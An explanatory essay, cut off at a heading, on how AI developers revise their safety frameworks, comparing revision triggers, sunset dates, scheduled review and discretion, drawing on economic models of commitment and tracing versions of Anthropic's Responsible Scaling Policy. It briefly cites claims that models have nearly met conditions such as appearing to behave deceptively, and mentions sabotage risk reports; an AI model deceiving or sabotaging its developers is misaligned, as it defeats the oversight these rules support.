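# Pre-specified revision triggers versus discretionary review of AI safety rules

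## What counts as an AI safety rule, and how can one be revised?

An AI safety rule is a standing statement of what an organisation or person will or will not do to reduce risk from artificial intelligence. Companies publish such rules, legislatures enact them, and individuals set them for themselves. AI models gain abilities from month to month, and researchers keep learning which of those abilities are dangerous, so a rule that made sense when it was written can turn out too weak, too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. But a rule does not restrain anyone if its authors can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Authors can decide in advance how a rule may change, by naming the observations that would justify a change, giving the rule an expiry date or fixing dates for review, or they can leave the decision to judgement at the time.

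### Companies, legislatures and individuals

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for catastrophic risk and responds to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version appeared in September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though most of the industry's risk management remains voluntary.

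A statutory duty binds a company whether or not the company agrees. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework. Companies' voluntary frameworks came first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the Californian act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has since published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices line up with the Californian act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power. OpenAI can revise the Preparedness Framework on its own authority, but only lawmakers can revise the Californian act.

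Some rules are personal. An engineer might resolve to resign if their employer ever releases a model that has crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds without the promised safeguards. Colleagues could confirm whether that had happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive offers a vaguer rule on the company's behalf. After stating a belief that people can build AI safely, Amodei (2026) adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This rule depends on a change of mind, so no outsider could tell when its condition had been met.

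### How to read an if-then rule

A frontier framework consists mostly of if-then commitments, which require certain protections if a model has a certain ability. Each commitment has three parts. The capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The evaluation tests whether a model has reached that threshold or is close to it. The required safeguard is what the developer must then do.

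The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the threshold is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. Until the developer can do both, it should neither deploy nor store the model.

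Evaluation is the hard part, because nobody will run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the model over chat to learn where advice helps most. Usually they just ask the model biology or chemistry questions that are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the threshold, but doing well is only weak evidence that it has reached it. A careful framework therefore includes a buffer, requiring safeguards once test results suggest that the model is near the threshold. Even then, testers can miss what a model can do by prompting it badly, or credit it with skill when it has memorised the answers.

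OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses this if-then form. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls and protections against misuse that meet its High standard before any outside release. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it has not yet done. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having fixed in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders, which can order deeper study and makes recommendations to top management.

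Such a rule was triggered in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first, and the resulting need for stronger safeguards.

If-then rules also vary in how firmly the developer has promised the "then". *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces the pledge companies made at the 2024 summit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) likewise committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 has a table that lists thresholds alongside Anthropic's own plan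 and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Safeguard triggers and revision triggers

A safeguard trigger is a pre-stated observation that requires action under a rule without changing the rule. For example, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the company's obligations changed, but it did not have to reword its rule. A revision trigger is a pre-stated observation that permits or requires changing the rule itself.

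Suppose a developer has this rule: "If a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, we will add a filter that blocks such conversations." The ability is a safeguard trigger. Testers check each new model for it, and a model that lacks it needs no filter, but the rule still applies to later models. Now suppose the developer adds a second sentence: "If two laboratory trials find that novices with an unfiltered model do no better than novices with a search engine, we may drop the filter requirement." That finding is a revision trigger. It concerns the effect of such models in general, so it covers every model of that kind. A revision trigger can also tighten a rule. For example, the developer could commit to lowering the threshold if the trials found that much weaker models already helped novices.

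Writing a revision trigger resembles pre-registration in science. Before researchers see the evidence, they record what they will measure and what conclusion each result would support, which makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks contain many safeguard triggers but few revision triggers. The clearest revision trigger is OpenAI's provision on rival releases, which allows but does not require OpenAI to adjust its own safeguard requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

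An escape clause, by contrast, allows a rule to be set aside in stated circumstances without being revised. The imaginary developer might let a public health agency use the unfiltered model during an outbreak, after which the rule would apply again unchanged. Some duties also end under stated conditions. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless" it no longer believes that its lead is significant. The duty would then end without any revision to the policy.

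### One rule under four modes of revision

Besides the revision trigger, rule-writers have three other ways to decide when a rule changes. A sunset date is when a rule, or an exemption from one, lapses unless someone renews it. In a scheduled review, they re-examine the rule at fixed intervals, without presuming it will change. Under discretionary review, those in charge revise the rule whenever they judge it warranted, with no conditions set beforehand. The examples below show the filter rule under each.

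| Mode | What the developer writes | If trials show the filter is needless | If no new evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision trigger | "If two trials find no benefit to novices, we may drop the filter." | The developer may drop the filter once the second trial reports. | The rule stands indefinitely. |
| Sunset date | "This rule ends after two years unless the board renews it." | The filter stays until the date, then goes unless the board renews the rule. | The rule still lapses unless the board renews it. |
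| Scheduled review | "Our safety team re-examines this rule every January." | The filter stays until January, when the reviewers can propose dropping it. | The reviewers look, find nothing new and leave the rule alone. |
| Discretionary review | "We may update this policy." | The developer may drop the filter the next day, or ignore the trials. | The developer may keep the filter, or drop it anyway to save money. |

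The modes differ most when nobody acts. A sunset date then ends the protection, while the other three modes usually leave it in place. If the sunset date applies to an exemption instead, inaction restores the protection. The modes also differ in how they handle unforeseen kinds of evidence. For example, if the trials never happen but the developer discovers that the filter is blocking vaccine researchers, the revision trigger does not apply. A January review could consider the problem, but months late. Only discretion allows an immediate response, but it also lets the developer drop the filter for no good reason.

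Real frameworks combine these modes. The RSP relies mainly on discretion. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can propose changes for the board's approval without waiting for any condition to be met. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic author writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic has also used events to prompt review, promising in 2025 to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. OpenAI reviews the categories of risk that it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information", which is part schedule and part discretion. It also wrote in 2025 that it expected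 to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026, with Astra close to that level, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Astra's approach to the Critical level, which called for stronger safeguards, had also become an occasion for changing the rule.

Outsiders can take part in any of the modes. In external review, an outside party examines a decision or document and comments on it but cannot block it. In external sign-off, an outside party must approve a change before it takes effect. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees separate from the company's shareholders, before it changes the RSP, but it does not need the LTBT's approval. The LTBT does have the right to approve the choice of outside experts who review Anthropic's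 risk reports.

### Judgement over whether a condition has been met

Someone still has to judge whether an observation named in advance has occurred. OpenAI decides this using test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under version 2.0 of the RSP, whose text appears in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

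Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number but still leaves much room for judgment. Anthropic considers it met if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. A footnote defines "double" as two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, so doubling the rate means a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18.

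The threshold combines exact arithmetic with the inexact terms "expects" and "plausible". In a technical report dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) observes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

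Anthropic had met a similar problem in February. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier form of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. That condition is easier to judge than the threshold itself.

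Critics can also argue that a condition has already been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI appearing to behave deceptively, and concludes that models have "done or nearly-done" all of them. A developer and a critic could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "nearly-done" is enough to meet a condition.

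Other ways of revising a rule require judgement at different points. If a rule is due to lapse, a board decides whether to renew it. In a review, the reviewers decide whether what they have read justifies changing the rule.

### Loosening, tightening and clarifying

A loosening edit permits something the old rule forbade, or requires less of the developer. A tightening edit does the reverse. A clarifying edit makes the wording plainer without changing what is allowed or forbidden.

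A single edit often doesn't fit neatly into one category of revision. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its Responsible Scaling Policy clarified an ambiguous definition of the interval and lengthened it to six months, which on its face also loosened the rule. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed, poorer tests. If so, fewer evaluations could have meant better protection. Whether the edit counts as loosening therefore depends on whether one compares the wording of the two versions or their likely effects.

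When the old text is ambiguous, it can also be hard to tell whether a revision clarifies a rule or changes it. The automated-research threshold in version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster overall progress or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specified faster overall progress. Because higher productivity does not necessarily speed up progress to the same degree, anyone who had held the other reading could see the new threshold as harder to reach. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the version's changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in this one. Such edits matter to anyone worried about quiet erosion, the gradual weakening of a rule through changes that outsiders do not notice. A redline, a copy of the document with every change from the previous version marked, helps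 readers find the new wording, but they still have to work out its effect.

OpenAI's provision on rival releases divides opinion for a related reason. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it alongside "stronger requirements" and stresses the conditions attached. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the provision and the end of mandatory testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation. The provision is looser than a promise never to lower safeguards. But OpenAI could already rewrite its framework, so a public list of conditions for one kind of change is a modest tightening, provided that OpenAI does not use its general discretion to get around those conditions.

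## Why would an organisation limit its own freedom to change a rule?

A developer may be better off giving up the power to rewrite its safety framework, even though it could keep that power and choose not to use it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with central banks, public spending and retirement savings. They found that the freedom to decide later can leave a decision-maker worse off, either because other people act on what they expect the decision to be, or because temptation will distort it when the time comes. They weigh these problems against the harm of keeping a rule that no longer fits.

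### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a well-meaning and well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people knew that the government would never build these defences, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that it will protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they build there, and the government pays for levees that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

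Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less. In both cases, the plan that was best at the outset is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, even though nobody has learned anything new. Economists call this time inconsistency. According to the background paper for the pair's Nobel Prize (2004), their key insight was that many policy decisions have this problem.

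Kydland and Prescott's best-known case is inflation. In their model, unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Suppose that the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, everyone expects prices to stay flat, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. By creating 2% inflation, the government can cut unemployment to 4%, and it may well think the trade worthwhile. But workers and firms can work this out too, so they come to expect more inflation, until the government no longer gains by exceeding their expectations. At that point expected and actual inflation are equal, and unemployment is back at 5% but prices are higher. A government that could not create inflation would have had the same unemployment and stable prices.

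The government in this model considers the whole future, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem. When it makes a choice today, it cannot take into account how that choice affected the decisions people made yesterday in expectation of it, because those decisions are already in the past. It can account for that effect only by committing to a choice beforehand.

An AI developer could get into the same position. Suppose it promises that, until it has a working filter, it will not release a model that can guide novices through growing a pathogen. If its engineers believe the promise, they build the filter early, because the product cannot ship without it. If they expect the company to relax the rule, they work on the product instead, and the company reaches launch day with a finished model, waiting customers and no filter. Relaxing the rule may by then be the best choice left. People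 outside the company also rely on such rules. A rival that pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to hold back dangerous models has less reason to keep its pledge if it expects the others to break theirs, and a legislature may not regulate a risk because it trusts a company's promise to deal with it.

### Pressure and motivated reasoning

In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the government's goals stay the same, but real organisations' goals often change. A company may rank caution above speed while a dangerous model is years away, then put speed first once a competitor has launched one. Its leaders can foresee this and may want to limit their own later choices, much as a person who expects to overspend puts money where it is hard to reach.

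Motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by the conclusion one hopes to reach, is harder to guard against because the people doing it think they are being fair. AI evaluations leave plenty of room for it, since even a high score on a biology test is weak evidence of danger. An executive who wants to launch can focus on the ways the test overstates the danger, but with nothing at stake might have focused on the ways it understates it. Pre-registration makes this kind of selective reading harder.

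### What a binding rule gives up

Suppose a government tells its central bank to hold inflation at 2%. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that this would be bad policy in a recession, a bank run or a war, so the government would like to add an exception for circumstances that justify departing from the target. But nobody can list all those circumstances, and a clause loose enough to cover them would also cover helping the government win an election. Lohmann attributes the difficulty to deep uncertainty, because people do not know which events to expect and their models of the economy regularly turn out to be wrong. The economists Halac and Yared make a similar point about constitutional limits on public spending, which cannot prescribe a policy for every shock.

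A rule can also prevent a decision-maker from using knowledge that only it has. A developer knows about unpublished test results, security weaknesses and early signs of what its next model can do. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, so a rule they are meant to police has to leave much of it out. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, among others, has argued against rigid commitments in AI.

Whether an organisation should bind itself to a rule depends on its circumstances. The US Federal Reserve economist Orphanides (1999) modelled a central bank that faced Kydland and Prescott's problem but also benefited from flexibility. He found that adopting a rule was best only under certain conditions. Researchers have since used models to look for arrangements that keep some of the benefits of both rules and flexibility.

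### Making exceptions costly

One way to bind a government is to hand the decision to someone less easily tempted. *Central Bank Independence*, a study of monetary institutions, sets out the standard version, which comes from the economist Kenneth Rogoff. Society's loss from inflation π and unemployment u is

½π² + ½χ(u − u′)²

where u′ is the unemployment rate that society wants and χ is the weight it puts on reaching it. The government appoints a "conservative" central banker, who multiplies the inflation term by 1 + ε. A larger ε brings average inflation down, but it also makes the banker respond less well to shocks. The best ε is therefore higher where the temptation to inflate is stronger and lower where shocks to productivity are more variable. On this logic, an AI developer should bind itself more tightly the more it expects to be tempted, and less tightly the more it expects to be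 surprised.

Lohmann's own model, published in 1992, adds an escape clause. The politician who appoints the conservative banker keeps the power to override or dismiss the banker, but only at a cost, c. Overriding is worthwhile only if

loss under the banker's policy − loss under the politician's preferred policy > c

In ordinary times, the politician would gain little by overriding the banker, so the banker's policy stands. An extreme shock can raise that gain above c, the penalty for overriding. The banker anticipates this and concedes just enough to make overriding not worthwhile. Lohmann later explained that the politician never dismisses the banker in this model, yet policy still adjusts in extreme circumstances. The politician would have full discretion if c were zero, and the banker would never concede if c were unlimited.

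A fixed penalty for making exceptions works only if the justified exceptions are also the most tempting ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's leaders gain 10 from dropping an outdated rule and 6 from dropping a sound one. If any exception carries a penalty of 8, perhaps in public embarrassment, they will drop the outdated rule and keep the sound one. But if a rival's launch raises the gain from dropping the sound rule to 15, they will drop that rule too, and any penalty large enough to stop them would also keep the outdated rule in place.

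The penalty for making an exception would work better if it fell only on unjustified exceptions, and whether it does depends on who is judging. Voters can remove a government, but Lohmann argues that they cannot follow the details of monetary policy and so will punish justified exceptions too. Specialists can tell the difference. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year and regularly missed it. Each time it explained why to an audience of experts, and its reputation did not suffer. But experts are few and cannot do much harm to a government they disapprove of. AI safety frameworks have a similarly small and well-informed audience, which can recognise an unjustified exception but may be unable to penalise the developer for it.

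Nobody can force a company to keep a purely voluntary framework. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a central bank in a similar position, which must find it worthwhile to keep its own rule while facing political pressure that outsiders cannot observe. Even under the best available rule, extreme pressure can lead to a period of high inflation before the bank returns to low inflation. The threat of such a period helps keep the bank disciplined the rest of the time. An occasional lapse therefore need not mean that a self-enforced rule has failed, but the rule has failed if there is no way to return to it afterwards.

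Evidence from central banks gives some support to binding. *Central Bank Independence* compares about twenty industrial countries between 1972 and 1992 and finds lower inflation where central banks were more independent. It finds no clear effect on average growth and no sign that growth was more variable, so the expected drawback of inflexibility did not appear. However, these are correlations, and an independent central bank still uses its own judgement, so they are better evidence for moving a decision away from politicians than for fixing it in advance. The study also reports that a theory built on Lohmann's model, which predicted more independence where the temptation to inflate was greater, failed an empirical test. The test used measures of how conservative the law made the bank, whereas the theory concerned how hard the bank was to override, but the result still leaves open whether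 those who most need to bind themselves do so.

### A floor with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person deciding how much to spend now and how much to save. Beforehand, the person wants to maximise

θU(c) + W(k)

where U(c) is the satisfaction from spending c now, W(k) is the satisfaction from having k later, and θ measures how pressing today's needs turn out to be. When the moment arrives, the person maximises

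θU(c) + βW(k)

instead. The number β is at most 1, and the lower it is, the stronger the temptation to spend. Only the person ever learns θ. Without temptation, complete freedom would be best. If θ were known in advance, the best plan would remove all choice. With both temptation and private knowledge, Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings. Above the minimum, people can respond to their needs as they see fit.

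The minimum rules out spending that no real need could justify. Someone with need θ and temptation β behaves exactly like an untempted person with need θ/β. If β is 0.8 and real needs never exceed 1.5, a person whose need is 1.3 will spend as though it were 1.3/0.8, or about 1.63. No real need could justify that much spending, so forbidding it does no harm. The best minimum is a little stricter and also restrains some people whose spending a real need could have explained. The minimum rises as temptation grows.

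A simple minimum is the whole solution under a fairly mild condition, roughly that greater needs do not become rarer too abruptly. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best arrangement can also include "money burning", a deliberate waste of resources attached to some choices, in cases where the original paper had ruled it out. Making a tempting option wasteful is somewhat like Lohmann's costly override.

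The equivalent for an AI developer would be a minimum set of safeguards. Its leaders could add or remove safeguards above that minimum based on their private knowledge, but they could not go below it, whatever their reasons.

Amador and colleagues also note that if an outside party could observe and verify θ, there would be no trade-off, because the rule could state what to do for each value. This is the theoretical case for a revision trigger, and it holds only if others can check the condition. In 2013, the Bank of England tied its guidance on interest rates to a 7% unemployment threshold. Outsiders can check an unemployment rate much more easily than a developer's opinion of its own model.

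### Exceptions that someone checks

Between facts that anyone can verify and facts that nobody can, there are many that an outsider could verify with some effort. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, examine these. A principal sets limits for an agent who knows more than she does but is biased towards higher actions, such as a legislature dealing with an administration that likes to spend. She can pay to check what the agent knows. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause:

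- without a check, the agent may choose any action up to the threshold
- after a check, the agent takes whatever action above the threshold the verified facts make efficient

The agent thus decides small matters alone but has to prove its case for large ones. In a safety framework, a developer might correct definitions and adjust testing intervals by itself, but would need an outsider to confirm its evidence before dropping a major safeguard.

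If checking is more expensive, the best rule can require verification only for middling actions and let the agent take some larger ones without it. This requires the principal to commit to outcomes that she will know are inefficient once she has seen the evidence. If she can't, the threshold with an escape clause is always best. This gives some support to simple rules, since a board or regulator would find it hard to insist on a plainly wasteful outcome after learning the facts.

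### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations can trade off. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a safety rule is outdated and a 0.7 probability that it is still sound. Keeping an outdated rule costs 10, in lost products or effort that would have been better spent elsewhere. Dropping a sound rule costs 40, because it exposes people to the danger the rule was meant to prevent. The expected cost of any way of revising is then

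0.3 × (share of outdated rules kept) × 10 + 0.7 × (share of sound rules dropped) × 40

| Way of revising | Outdated rules dropped | Sound rules dropped | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 0% | 0% | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 |
| Discretion under pressure | 95% | 30% | 0.15 + 8.4 = 8.55 |
| Good trigger | 60% | 5% | 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 |
| Poor trigger | 30% | 15% | 2.1 + 4.2 = 6.3 |
| Discretion without pressure | 95% | 3% | 0.15 + 0.84 = 0.99 |

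Leaders who are free of pressure do best by a wide margin. They see nearly everything that matters and seldom drop a rule they should have kept. The same leaders under pressure do worst, although they are just as good at spotting outdated rules. The good trigger misses 40% of outdated rules but still leads to less than a third of the losses that discretion under pressure does. However, the good trigger is only slightly better than never revising, and the poor trigger leads to more than twice the losses of never revising.

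Whether discretion is better than the good trigger depends on how often leaders would drop a sound rule. If they still catch 95% of outdated rules and drop a share f of sound ones, the expected loss under discretion is 0.15 + 28f. This is lower than the good trigger's 2.6 only if f is below 2.45/28, or 8.75%. The limit for the poor trigger is about 22%, so leaders with fairly weak self-control could still do better than a badly chosen condition.

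The ranking also depends on how quickly rules go out of date. If 80% of rules are outdated when someone looks at them and the other numbers stay the same, discretion under pressure has an expected loss of 2.8, compared with 3.6 for the good trigger and 8 for never revising. Discretion does better than the trigger here because there are few sound rules to drop by mistake and many outdated ones for the trigger to miss. This advantage begins when about 74% of rules are outdated. If only 20% are, never revising has an expected loss of 2.0 and beats even the good trigger, at 2.4. Someone who thinks that AI makes most safety rules obsolete within a year can therefore accept every other number in the table and still prefer discretion.

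### What the models leave out

In the example, as in the model of savings, the danger is that someone will relax a rule too readily. AI safety rules can also be too weak from the start, or become too weak as models improve. A company under pressure will be slow to tighten them, and a trigger that covers only loosening will not help. Suppose there were also a 0.1 probability that a rule was too weak, that leaving it alone would cost 40, and that pressured leaders would tighten it only 30% of the time. This would add 0.1 × 0.7 × 40 = 2.8 to the expected cost, which is more than the entire cost of the good trigger. Setting minimum safeguards would not solve this problem, because it allows leaders to adopt stronger ones but gives them no reason to.

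The models described here also have a single decision-maker, or one principal and one agent, whereas AI developers compete. If one company keeps a costly safeguard and a rival does not, the public may get little of the protection and the careful company may lose customers. That weakens the case for a rule that binds one company whatever the others do. But if one company's retreat leads others to follow, dropping a sound rule does more damage than the 40 in the example. Amador and colleagues discuss people whose spending harms others, but in their version a planner sets the limits for everyone. AI developers worldwide have no such planner, which is one reason OpenAI's framework has a provision on rival releases and Anthropic's separates its own plan from its recommendations for the industry.

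Finally, whoever sets the limits in these models doesn't have the bias that the limits are meant to control. In the savings model, this is the earlier self, before temptation arrives, and in Halac and Yared's model it is the principal. An AI developer usually writes its own triggers, and by then it already has competitors, investors and a product schedule. It can pick a condition it expects to meet soon, or word one loosely enough to decide later that it has been met. In the example, a company that gave itself the poor trigger would do worse than one that never revised its rules, and it could still truthfully claim to have published its conditions in advance.

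## What has happened when AI developers revised rules at their own discretion?

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Thirteen months passed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, but five versions took effect in the first seven months of 2026. The company used its discretion to drop its best-known commitment in February 2026 and to slow its own work that November, when no rule required it to.

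| Version | In force from | Main change | Nearest major launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Named tests removed from the policy | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next safety level in advance | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
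| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more implied commitment to pause; new public reports and goals | Under three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer wording on automated research and on the freedom to pause | The same month as Claude Mythos Preview |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the LTBT over external review | The same month as Claude Mythos Preview |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | The month before Claude Fable 5 |

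Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps version 3.0's division between what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry.

### From named tests to a narrower security standard

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them. The policy also named some of the tests, including placeholder tasks for judging whether a model could work on its own.

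A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses besides the late evaluations. It had replaced the placeholder tasks with others that it considered a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of many answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to give the required early warning, a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, because Anthropic lacked the techniques to predict that far ahead with confidence. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

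Version 2.0 therefore removed the named tests from the policy. Anthropic would instead choose tests for each model and use them to argue that the model was far from a threshold. The placeholder tasks had gone out of date within a year, which supports discretion. But outsiders can check whether a company ran a named test much more easily than they can check whether it chose good tests.

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic both tightened and loosened the rules. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated research in two. It also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it had a model that needed ASL-3. In its log entry for the version, Anthropic described the additions but did not mention the dropped promise.

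Six weeks later, version 2.2 changed a footnote about which potential thieves of model weights ASL-3 security must stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and announced that it had the required protections in place.

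Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at the time and later led the work on version 3.0, has described confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 security meant. Some people thought it had to stop even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met even without its most laborious new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. On this account, the footnote clarified what the standard had always meant. A less charitable explanation, equally consistent with the edit and its timing, is that Anthropic removed the part of the standard it was about to fail.

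### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed language on training and deploying dangerous models that many readers had taken as a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. It also moved protection of model weights against state-level attackers from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, and stopped specifying safeguards more than one capability level ahead.

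GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, and it took on new duties. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explaining why it went ahead with them. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals that it considered "ambitious but achievable". Finally, it would make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could adopt them at a similar cost.

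The rewrite reversed the policy's default. Anthropic's earlier policy set strong requirements for future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. GovAI explains that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If competitors do nothing, the strong requirements now take effect only if Anthropic has a clear lead, whereas before they stood until Anthropic acted to remove them.

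Anthropic gave two main reasons for replacing its old policy with version 3.0. It said that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. This second problem was current. Two weeks before version 3.0 replaced the lower automated-research threshold, Anthropic had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

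Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause. In version 1.0 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 widened it to cover cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

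Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke this clause, and did not think the idea was obviously wrong. He rejected it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, the old requirements and the new roadmap, and would have needed emphatic instructions to ignore the old requirements. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He thought other developers might instead learn that a company can scrap inconvenient commitments without consequence. He thought a reasoned revision made in advance would set a better example.

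But invoking the clause would have required Anthropic to identify a particular rival and take its case to the government, the kind of burden Lohmann attaches to using an exception. A general revision avoided that burden. It also lasted longer because it removed the old safeguards from Anthropic's commitments, whereas the clause would only have excused Anthropic from following them. Anthropic did lose trust by making the revision.

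### Karnofsky's defence

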